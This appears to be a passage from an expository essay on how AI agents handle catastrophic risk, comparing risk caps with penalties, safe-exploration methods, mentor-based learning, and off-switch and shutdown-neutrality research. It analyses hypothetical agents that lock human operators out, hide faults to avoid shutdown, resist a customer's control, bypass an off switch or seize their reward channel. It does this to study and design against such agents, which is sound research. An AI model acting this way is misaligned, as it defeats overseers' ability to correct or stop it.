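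Business simulations such as Vending-Bench and AutoVend come closer to testing whether such caution leads an agent to accumulate money, since an agent can earn money in them and has a use for a cash reserve. But both score an agent by what it owns at the end, so an agent that builds up cash to avoid bankruptcy looks the same as one that does so to raise its score.

An experimenter could distinguish caution about ruin from power-seeking by paying the agent for a fixed amount of work, such as keeping 20 machines stocked, and varying the risk of bankruptcy. If the agent saved more as the risk rose but stopped at a stable level, it would be behaving like Carroll's households. Saving without limit or trying to gain control of its suppliers would suggest power-seeking.

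## Forbidding catastrophe or putting a price on it

A developer who wants an agent to avoid bankruptcy, or any other catastrophe, has to choose between a constraint and a price. A constraint forbids plans that are too likely to end in catastrophe, however large their reward. A price lets the agent accept the risk if the reward is high enough. Taleb's rule about ruin is a constraint. The delivery robot put a price on its own destruction, which it counted as the loss of its future deliveries.

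### Ways to forbid

The usual framework for constraints is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Suppose the cost is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, and the agent doesn't discount. The expected total cost is then the probability of catastrophe, and the rule becomes a chance constraint, P(catastrophe) ≤ d. Discounting weakens this constraint. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 1% would allow a 2.7% chance of a catastrophe 100 steps from now.

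Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, apply a chance constraint to robots that explore unfamiliar places. Most exploration methods assume that a robot can recover from any mistake, which is false for a helicopter that can crash. Moldovan and Abbeel instead require the robot to stay where it can probably get back. Someone may recall it at a random time T, and it must then be able to reach its home state s₀ with probability at least δ:

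$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{return to } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

Here S_T is the robot's state when it is recalled, and π_r is its plan for returning. The average covers both the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings and ordinary chance. A safety level of δ = 0.98 allows a 2% chance that the robot can't return.

The robot needs a single return plan that works in most of the worlds it considers possible. Suppose it is sure that one of two routes would lead it home but can't tell which, and a wrong guess would strand it. Then it should stay at home.

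Checking whether any plan satisfies the exact rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter rule that a computer can apply in two steps, first finding the best way home from each state and then finding the best exploration plan that meets the safety level. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its algorithm starts from a set of safe states and expands it cautiously.

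A shield works on individual actions. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, describe it as a function S(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it isn't. The shield changes the agent's policy to

$$\pi_S(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{Z}$$

where Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If an agent would choose three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the shield blocks the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. If the shield blocks everything, the agent follows a default policy.

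Shperberg and colleagues' shield starts empty and blocks an action only after some agent has tried it with catastrophic results. This can't help a lone agent that can be ruined only once, but if a fleet shares the shield, it can protect the other copies after one is lost. In a simple simulation, agents with this shield caused fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than agents trained with several existing methods.

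Knowing what a shield should block can be hard, because the fatal mistake may come many steps before the crash, at the last point where the agent could still have avoided the crash. Moldovan and Abbeel also give an example in which the same action in the same state belongs to both a safe plan and an unsafe one, so no list of forbidden actions could separate the two plans.

### Ways to set a price

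The simplest way to weigh catastrophe against return is to give it a penalty C. The agent then maximises E[R] − C × P(catastrophe), where R is its return. Other objectives penalise bad returns in general, so nobody has to define a catastrophe.

One of these is the entropic objective:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right]$$

This quantity equals the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent, with the return in place of wealth. When β is small, it is roughly the mean return minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, it approaches the worst possible return.

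Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction q of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_q(R) = \max_z\left\{z - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-R,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best z is the cutoff that separates the worst cases from the rest. With q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

These rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose an agent can take a sure 80 points or accept a gamble that normally pays 100 but occasionally causes a large loss. The table shows the result of applying each rule to two such gambles, each with an expected loss of 10 points.

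| Rule | 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Worth 89, accept | Worth 89.9, accept |
| Entropic, β = 0.001 | Worth 80.2, accept | Worth −3,132, refuse |
| CVaR, worst 5% of cases | Worth −120, refuse | Worth −102, refuse |
| Cap of 0.5% on the chance of a loss | Refuse | Accept |

The entropic objective gives exponentially more weight to larger losses, while the cap does not depend on their size. A developer choosing between these rules therefore first has to decide whether a rare disaster is worse than a smaller, more frequent one.

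### When a cap and a price agree

Suppose option A pays 100 with a 0.9% risk of catastrophe, and option B pays 10,000 with a 1.1% risk. Neither pays anything if the catastrophe happens. Under a 1% cap, the agent must choose A. With a penalty, it chooses A only if

$$99.1 - 0.009\,C > 9{,}890 - 0.011\,C$$

which requires a catastrophe to cost more than about 4.9 million.

If the agent can also do nothing, no penalty for catastrophe makes A the best choice. A is better than doing nothing only if the penalty is below about 11,000, and with a penalty that low, B is far better than A. A penalty therefore cannot always lead to the same choice as a cap.

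The two do match under certain conditions, which come from the theory of Lagrange multipliers. The method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\big(P(\text{catastrophe}) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier λ acts as a price. Suppose the agent may choose between policies at random, and at least one policy has a risk strictly below the cap. Then some λ exists for which the best policy under the cap also maximises this penalised objective. That λ measures how fast the expected reward would rise if the developer loosened the cap slightly. It is zero if the cap rules out nothing the agent wants to do.

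In the example, an agent that may randomise should take B with probability 10/11 and otherwise do nothing. Its overall risk is exactly 1%, and it earns 8,991 on average. At the matching price, about 899,000, B and doing nothing are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the lottery to always taking B, which would exceed the cap. The developer may also dislike a rule that lets an agent take a forbidden risk if it chooses at random whether to take it.

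The matching price depends on which options are available. If B's reward were 100,000, the cap would allow the same lottery, but the matching price would be about 9 million. With the price still at 899,000, the agent would take B every time. A fixed price therefore lets the agent take more risk as rewards grow, while a cap holds the risk constant.

### Repeated risks and the edge of the cap

A low cap on the risk of each task can still allow a high total risk over the agent's lifetime. An independent 1% risk on each of 100 tasks adds up to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Keeping the total to 1% would require a cap of about 0.01% per task. A developer could cap the lifetime risk instead, but the agent would then have to count the risks it had already taken, because resetting the 1% allowance each day would let the total keep growing.

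A cap can also create a strong motive to acquire resources. Suppose some equipment would reduce option B's risk from 1.1% to 1.0%. An agent under a 1% cap that can't randomise could then switch from A to B, so it would pay up to about 9,800 for the equipment. An agent with a penalty of 500,000 would take B either way and pay only about 510. If the remaining risk comes from other people, the resource that reduces it might be control over them.

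Once B's risk is within the cap, however, the capped agent has no reason to reduce it further, while the agent with the penalty always places some value on doing so.

### When every action carries some risk

Moldovan and Abbeel reject a cap of zero because an unlucky sequence of events can break almost any physical system. They tested their rule on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 time steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them, so it could become trapped. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

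| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Exploration impossible |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so a rover held to even the strict 0.98 level explored more. A rover that planned as though its average estimate of the terrain were correct did as badly as the one with no rule.

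When no action satisfies a zero cap, the agent needs another way to choose. It could minimise the risk first and consider reward only to break ties. This rule always gives an answer, but under it no reward can justify even a tiny extra risk.

Such a rule can justify gaining control. For example, an agent running a power station could do its ordinary job for 100 points, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Or it could first lock the human operators out of the control room, which would lower its payoff to 50 points and the risk to 0.4%.

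| Rule | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Cap of 1% | Does its ordinary job |
| Cap of 0.45% | Locks the operators out |
| Penalty for catastrophe | Locks them out if the penalty is above about 50,000 |
| Minimise risk first | Locks them out |

The agent that minimises risk first would lock the operators out even if doing so lowered the risk by only one in a billion. A very large penalty has much the same effect. The 1% cap works better here because it lets the agent stop reducing risk once the level is acceptable, just as an insurer with a fixed risk tolerance can stop at a finite reserve. But if the developer tightens the cap to 0.45%, locking the operators out becomes the only permitted choice.

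The developer could also forbid the agent from locking anyone out. That would remove this route to control but not the motive, so the agent might find another that the developer hadn't thought of.

### Blocking and penalising in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, compared blocking catastrophes with penalizing them in three Atari games. They counted it as a catastrophe if the agent moved its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or died on the first level of Road Runner.

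Saunders and colleagues had a person watch each agent for about four and a half hours, block catastrophic actions and replace them with safe ones. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocked agents caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the agent found situations where the classifier failed.

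Other agents received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked them after the initial period. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the most an agent could earn in a game, so no later reward could outweigh it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because agents that had learned to avoid catastrophes gradually forgot how bad they were and had to cause more to relearn it.

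This is a weakness of those learning algorithms, not of penalties in principle, but it shows that setting a large enough penalty doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will act on it. Blocking avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, but it requires someone who can recognise the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment, and they estimate that other Atari games would need years of human oversight.

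### Catastrophes nobody has listed

Caps and penalties are of little use when nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent in this position. In each of T rounds, it sees a situation x and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise

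$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

which is its chance of surviving every round. Like Kelly's returns, these chances multiply.

The agent never observes μ. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to shrink towards zero. The usual standard in learning theory requires this only of the average regret per round, which allows any number of disasters if they become rare enough.

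They assume that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. They prove that even under this assumption, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided.

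The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. A mistake in one section adds little risk, but advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds. No mistake adds more than 0.005% to the risk in a round. But the agent gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving all the rounds is at most about one in 77,000.

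The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that ordinary methods can learn. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension provided the situations aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how complicated a set of rules is. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions.

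With this algorithm, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question fall to zero as the planned run gets longer. Total regret falls, even though there are more rounds, because the algorithm uses a stricter definition of "similar" for longer runs, which makes its remaining mistakes less dangerous. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be reckless too.

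### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not get anything useful done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that maximise reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two irreversible actions. One leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which. Some earlier theories would count an agent in Hell as successful, because they compare it only with what anyone could achieve from there. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who started where the agent did and may have gone to Heaven.

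They prove that if an algorithm's total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R in every allowed environment, its regret in reward over T steps is at most (T + 1) × R. If R shrinks towards zero, the average loss of reward per step does too. The proof splits the loss into the part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in the states the agent has reached.

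The guarantee against catastrophe covers both parts because it applies to every allowed payoff function. The agent never sees its payoffs, so the same behaviour has to work for all of these functions. Under some of them, any harmful departure from the mentor's path is a catastrophe, including missing the way to Heaven.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody can yet do. Its guarantees also weaken quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question falls roughly as T raised to the power −1/(2n + 2). With ten numbers, halving that bound takes about four million times as many steps. The algorithm might do better than this worst-case bound, particularly if the agent could start with a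 record of the mentor's past decisions.

### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also give the agent a mentor, but it decides when to ask by considering how badly things might go. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction b of its beliefs, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

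$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in M_b} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here V is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true. An agent with b = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic". To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it picks a plausible world and a plausible mentor at random and estimates how well the mentor would do. It defers if that estimate is sufficiently higher than its own worst case, or if that worst case is zero.

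Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event E, there is a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. All the evidence so far fits this model as well as it fits the truth, so experience can't rule it out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include the model, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

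The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

$$1-\frac{1-b}{w_E}$$

where w_E is the initial probability of the model in which E ends all reward. If w_E is 0.0001, a 99% guarantee requires b = 0.999999. The developers don't need to describe E in advance, provided a computer could recognise it with limited time and memory.

The agent asks for help less and less often, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and can do better. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

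These results describe an idealised agent that nobody could run in a complex world, and they assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right. The protection also applies to good events, so the agent would avoid causing the first cure for a disease unless its mentor took the decisive step. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, but those agents assumed the worst possibility, even if it was implausible. Plaut and colleagues (2025) object that the performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position, however bad it is.

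### What asking for help does to the demand for resources

An agent that can ask for help has less need to prepare for surprises itself. A mentor is like the safety net that let Carroll's impatient households save less. The agent may still need some reserve to survive until the answer arrives. A self-driving car that asks for help on a motorway, for example, needs somewhere safe to stop.

The objective in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's paper does not itself discourage power-seeking. It rewards only survival, so an agent free to choose any plan would have the same reason as the power-station agent to lock people out. Their algorithm doesn't search for such plans. It tries to copy the mentor, so the agent will generally accumulate whatever the mentor would have, even if that means stockpiling.

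Cohen and Hutter's theory limits an agent's resources more directly. They prove that an unprecedented event is probably useless to a sufficiently pessimistic agent as a means to reward. Suppose the agent has never held more than ten spare batteries. Acquiring an eleventh would be unprecedented, so its worst-case value is zero, and the agent has no reason to exceed ten even though no one set that limit.

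However, the ceiling rises if the mentor ever buys an eleventh battery, and it does not stop the agent from always keeping ten, even if the mentor rarely did. The coin example shows that a pessimistic agent can repeat a profitable action more often than its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that might seize control of the keyboard or camera that determines its reward. Keeping that control might require taking over a great deal of infrastructure. An ordinary agent could benefit from trying this to find out whether it works. A pessimistic agent judges the plan by the worst plausible model, which may be one where its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are. Cohen and Hutter argue this informally, without a proof.

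All these theorems assume the mentor answers whenever the agent asks. A real mentor might be busy, change jobs or decide to stop helping. An agent that plans ahead and depends on the mentor for its safety would then have a reason to keep the mentor available. If it minimised risk before considering anything else, it might even try to stop the mentor from leaving.

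## Whose ruin counts, and whether shutdown is ruin

A mentor who can advise an agent can usually also switch it off. Whether a cautious agent will accept being switched off depends on whose loss counts as ruin under its objective.

Suppose the delivery robot's direct route goes past its owner's office instead of through a crowd. On each trip past the office, there is a 1% chance that the owner notices a fault and switches the robot off for good. If the objective counts only the robot's own deliveries, the arithmetic stays the same, and a far-sighted robot still goes the long way round. The detour that was ordinary prudence when it avoided a crowd now hides a fault from the owner.

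Now suppose that the objective counts the owner's losses instead, and that a faulty robot could injure someone and bankrupt the owner. Bankruptcy is then the absorbing state. The robot has a reason to go past the office, because the owner can prevent the bankruptcy by switching the robot off.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that the conflict in the first case arises for almost any goal that takes time to achieve, because a standing chance of early shutdown lowers how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve. The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect humans to correct its mistakes. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong that incentive is, so it doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

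### An agent with limited liability

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models agents with limited resources using a survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same list of actions, each with its own chances of various rewards. The agent starts with a budget, which its rewards raise or lower. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more.

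The agent can't lose more than it has. If its budget is b and an outcome Y carries a reward R(Y), the agent receives the clipped reward

$$\tilde{R}(Y,b)=\max\big(-b,\ R(Y)\big)$$

With a budget of 10, losses of 20 and 100 both count as a loss of 10. Limited liability protects company shareholders in a similar way. They can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts, so someone else bears the rest of the loss.

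Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the agent no preference for or against risk. It simply maximises its total expected reward over a fixed number of rounds. The value of having budget b in round t is then

$$v_t(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{R}(Y,b)\big]+\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b')$$

where b′ is the budget after the round. The first term makes dangerous actions look better than they are, because clipping hides the worst of their losses. The second term counts against them, because an agent with no budget has no future rewards.

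In the main example, the budget represents a user's patience with an AI assistant. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one, which goes into great depth. A satisfied user adds 10 points to the running total, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the total falls to zero, the user ends the conversation.

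| Action | User's reaction | Expected reward | Expected reward after clipping, budget 10 | Average loss beyond the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extreme answer because it upsets the user half as often as the moderate one. Any unhappy user will leave, so how unhappy the user is doesn't affect the choice. In the last round, the assistant makes the same choice at any budget below 50.

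The assistant becomes more careful when it has a long future to lose. Starting from a budget of 10, it could safely reach 21 by asking for more detail 11 times in a row. With a budget of 21, one dissatisfied reaction could no longer end the conversation. It could also reach 21 in two rounds by giving one extreme answer and then asking for detail once, if the user liked the answer.

The quick route saves nine rounds, each of which can later earn about 7 points, but it carries a 5% chance of losing all future points. By this rough calculation, the slow route is better only if more than about 180 rounds remain. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' results, the agent likewise stops taking the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

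### When termination makes an agent careful or reckless

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral, meaning that it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, because it can absorb the losses. A budget equal to the largest possible loss times the number of rounds left is always enough. For the assistant with 10 rounds left, that would be 1,000 points.

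An agent with a low budget and a long future puts survival first. It chooses the action most likely to get it through the next round if

$$\beta \ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon+\bar{v}-\underline{v}}{\bar{v}}$$

Here β is the smallest improvement in the chance of survival that the safest action offers over any other action, ε is the largest immediate reward the agent gives up by taking it, and v̄ and v̲ are the values of the future with the best and worst budgets. Suppose the future is worth between 960 and 1,000 points and taking the safest action means giving up 5 points now. The agent takes it if it improves the chance of survival by at least 4.5 percentage points.

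As the horizon grows, the future becomes more valuable. If an agent can also recover from a low budget within a few rounds, the required improvement shrinks towards zero. A similar theorem covers the chance of surviving all the remaining rounds.

An agent with a low budget and few rounds left can instead become risk-seeking. It chooses the action with the highest upside, meaning its expected reward if every loss counts as zero. In the last round, it always does this if that action's upside exceeds every other action's by at least the remaining budget. The assistant's three actions have upsides of 1, 9 and 9.5, so the theorem guarantees the extreme answer only for budgets up to 0.5. The assistant chooses it at budgets up to 50, so an agent can be reckless at much larger budgets than the theorem guarantees.

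Treating termination as ruin therefore doesn't reliably make an agent careful. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down after the next task has almost no future to protect, and any harm that appears after the shutdown won't reduce its reward. The delivery robot also took more risk near the end, when it crossed the crowd with 11 trips left, but it was risking only itself.

### Language models in a short game

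Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a small game. The player starts with $1 and each round chooses either a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money.

The golden coin gains nothing on average, so a risk-neutral player with full liability would never choose it. With limited liability and three rounds, starting with the golden coin gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the silver one. With ten rounds, starting with the silver coin is better.

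In the ten-round game, all five models chose silver first. In the three-round game, more thought led to bolder choices, as the theory predicts. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, chose gold when told they could think for as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, also chose silver.

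Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as qualitative illustrations, not statistical evidence. The models' explanations fit the theory less well than their choices do. The instructions never said that a bankrupt player could leave a debt unpaid. Claude wrote that a loss would leave it with −$9 but took the gamble anyway. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss in the last round, which contradicts its own three-round calculation. All five models are more than a year old.

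### Why larger penalties may not help

An agent's principal, the user or company it acts for, may have to pay for losses that exceed the agent's budget. In the survival bandit, raising the penalty for a bad outcome does not solve this problem, because it has no effect once the loss exceeds the budget. An assistant with 10 points loses only 10 whether the penalty for a very dissatisfied user is 100 or 1,000.

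The principal has to make a safer action more attractive instead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this can work if the safe action and the dangerous one share no possible outcomes. Asking for more detail meets this condition because it always leads to a neutral reaction, which no other action produces. With one round left and a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral reaction would prevent the extreme answer.

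Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that without this option the principal could not guarantee avoiding a very dissatisfied user. Strictly, the principal could still guarantee this by rewarding ordinary dissatisfaction, which only the moderate answer produces, but that would mean rewarding the assistant for annoying people.

The problem arises only if the agent's reward can run out. In training, a developer can often subtract 100 points at the end of an episode, however few the agent has earned, which removes limited liability. But an agent that works for money, as Forethought proposes, can't lose more than it owns, so one with $394 can't pay for a $10 million accident.

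The developer could also make the agent look further ahead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by the safer action's survival advantage. A longer horizon discourages last-round gambles, but it also means the agent loses more if it is shut down early.

### Treating the off switch as information

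An agent might accept shutdown if it thought the person pressing the switch knew something it didn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what the person wants. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Switching off has a value of zero.

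Suppose the robot thinks its action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because a rational person will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad. If U is the action's unknown value, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta=\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\Big\}$$

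which is 4 in this example. As long as the person is rational, Δ is never negative, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. Shutdown isn't ruin for this robot, because the robot's objective is the person's utility and the person shuts it down only when carrying on would be worse.

The robot can do better by waiting only if it believes that the person's decision to shut it down depends on whether the action is good, rather than on chance.

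People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the numerical example, if the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot waits only if e is below one third. A robot that is 98% sure its action is good would wait only if the person errs less than 4% of the time.

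A developer could keep the robot uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerating its uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who can't compare some outcomes, for example because they have conflicting aims. Their use of the off switch is then a less reliable guide to what they want.

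Even perfect rationality isn't enough if the agent has private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows the version of the computer's operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

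| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant bypasses the off switch to help the user, not to preserve itself.

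One remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. The user can then make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can report everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. But they show that allowing only limited messages can make an AI defer less, so partial communication isn't always an improvement.

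### Having no preference about running time

Another approach is to make an agent neutral about how long it runs. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote Forethought's proposal, describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

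*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains why an agent might try to control whether its shutdown button is pressed. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to get after one. Thornley's solution is to give the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers four coins to three if both runs last five steps, but it has no preference between three coins in two steps and any number of coins in five.

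Having no preference between two options is different from ranking them equally. Suppose an agent ranked a short run with three coins equal to a long run with three coins. It would still prefer a long run with four coins to a long run with three, so consistency would require it to prefer the long run with four coins to the short run with three. It would then have a reason to keep itself running. Thornley's agent avoids this because its ranking is incomplete. Clark accepts that the argument about settled goals doesn't apply to such an agent.

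Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins and could press a button that extended the game. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by

$$-\sum_{l}P(L=l)\,\log_2 P(L=l)$$

where L is the length of the run. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

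Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent much less productive. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the extended game offers 100. A neutral agent plays each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an agent that always extends the game collects 100. Both get a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because he will be richer for not paying whether or not he goes to jail. He ignores how his choice affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores how its choice affects which game it plays.

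Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Defenders of neutrality can also reply that real choices rarely fix the length of a run. If every action leaves some chance of each length, the agent can compare the actions separately for each length, so it may not need to choose at random.

But neutrality can also remove the caution that protects the agent. On the original direct route, the delivery robot earns 9 points per time step, compared with 4 on the safe route. For any given running time, the direct route is at least as good, so a neutral robot, which doesn't count stopping early as a loss, goes through the crowd every time.

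A developer could make the robot neutral only about deliberate shutdown, so that it still counted accidental destruction as a loss. The robot would then have to tell the two apart. It would also still have reason to hold a reserve against accidents.

Thorstad suggests that an agent might respect a request to stop, as his dog does when it drops food it has found on a walk and would rather eat. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that cares about human wishes would probably mind tampering once someone had asked it to stop, and it would also treat the request as a warning that something was wrong. Thorstad reports that Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with the button.

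### Counting the principal's losses

A developer could also define ruin as a loss from which the principal can't recover. The assistant would then count the user's full losses instead of clipping them. In the last round, the three actions would again be worth 1, 7 and 4.5, and the assistant would give the moderate answer.

This definition also separates shutdown from ruin. Suppose a trading agent manages a customer's $10,000 and the customer switches the agent off. The agent earns nothing more, but the customer still has the money. If the agent has been trading badly, the shutdown may prevent the customer's ruin.

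However, the agent might decide that handing control to the customer is riskier than keeping it. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance of bankruptcy if it stays in charge for a year and a 3% chance if the customer takes over. An agent that minimises this risk will resist shutdown to protect the customer, like the power-station agent that locked out its operators.

Clark argues that even a correctly specified concern for human welfare leaves this possibility open. Such a concern would stop an agent from destroying people, but not from making sure they never use their power to override the agent, since doing that need not harm anyone. Even if it did harm the overseers, the harm might count for little in a goal that adds up everyone's welfare, because one overseer among a million users accounts for only a millionth of the total.

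Clark also points out that the argument fails for an agent that expects oversight to correct its mistakes, which seems the most promising way to avoid its conclusion. If the trading agent thinks its estimates of 1% and 3% could be wrong, and that the customer may know something it doesn't, it has the same reason to defer as the robot in the off-switch game.

A cap on the risk can help too, as it did at the power station. A 5% cap on the chance of bankruptcy would give the agent no reason to resist. The developer could also treat the customer's loss of control over the money as a serious loss in itself.

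### Do language models resist shutdown?

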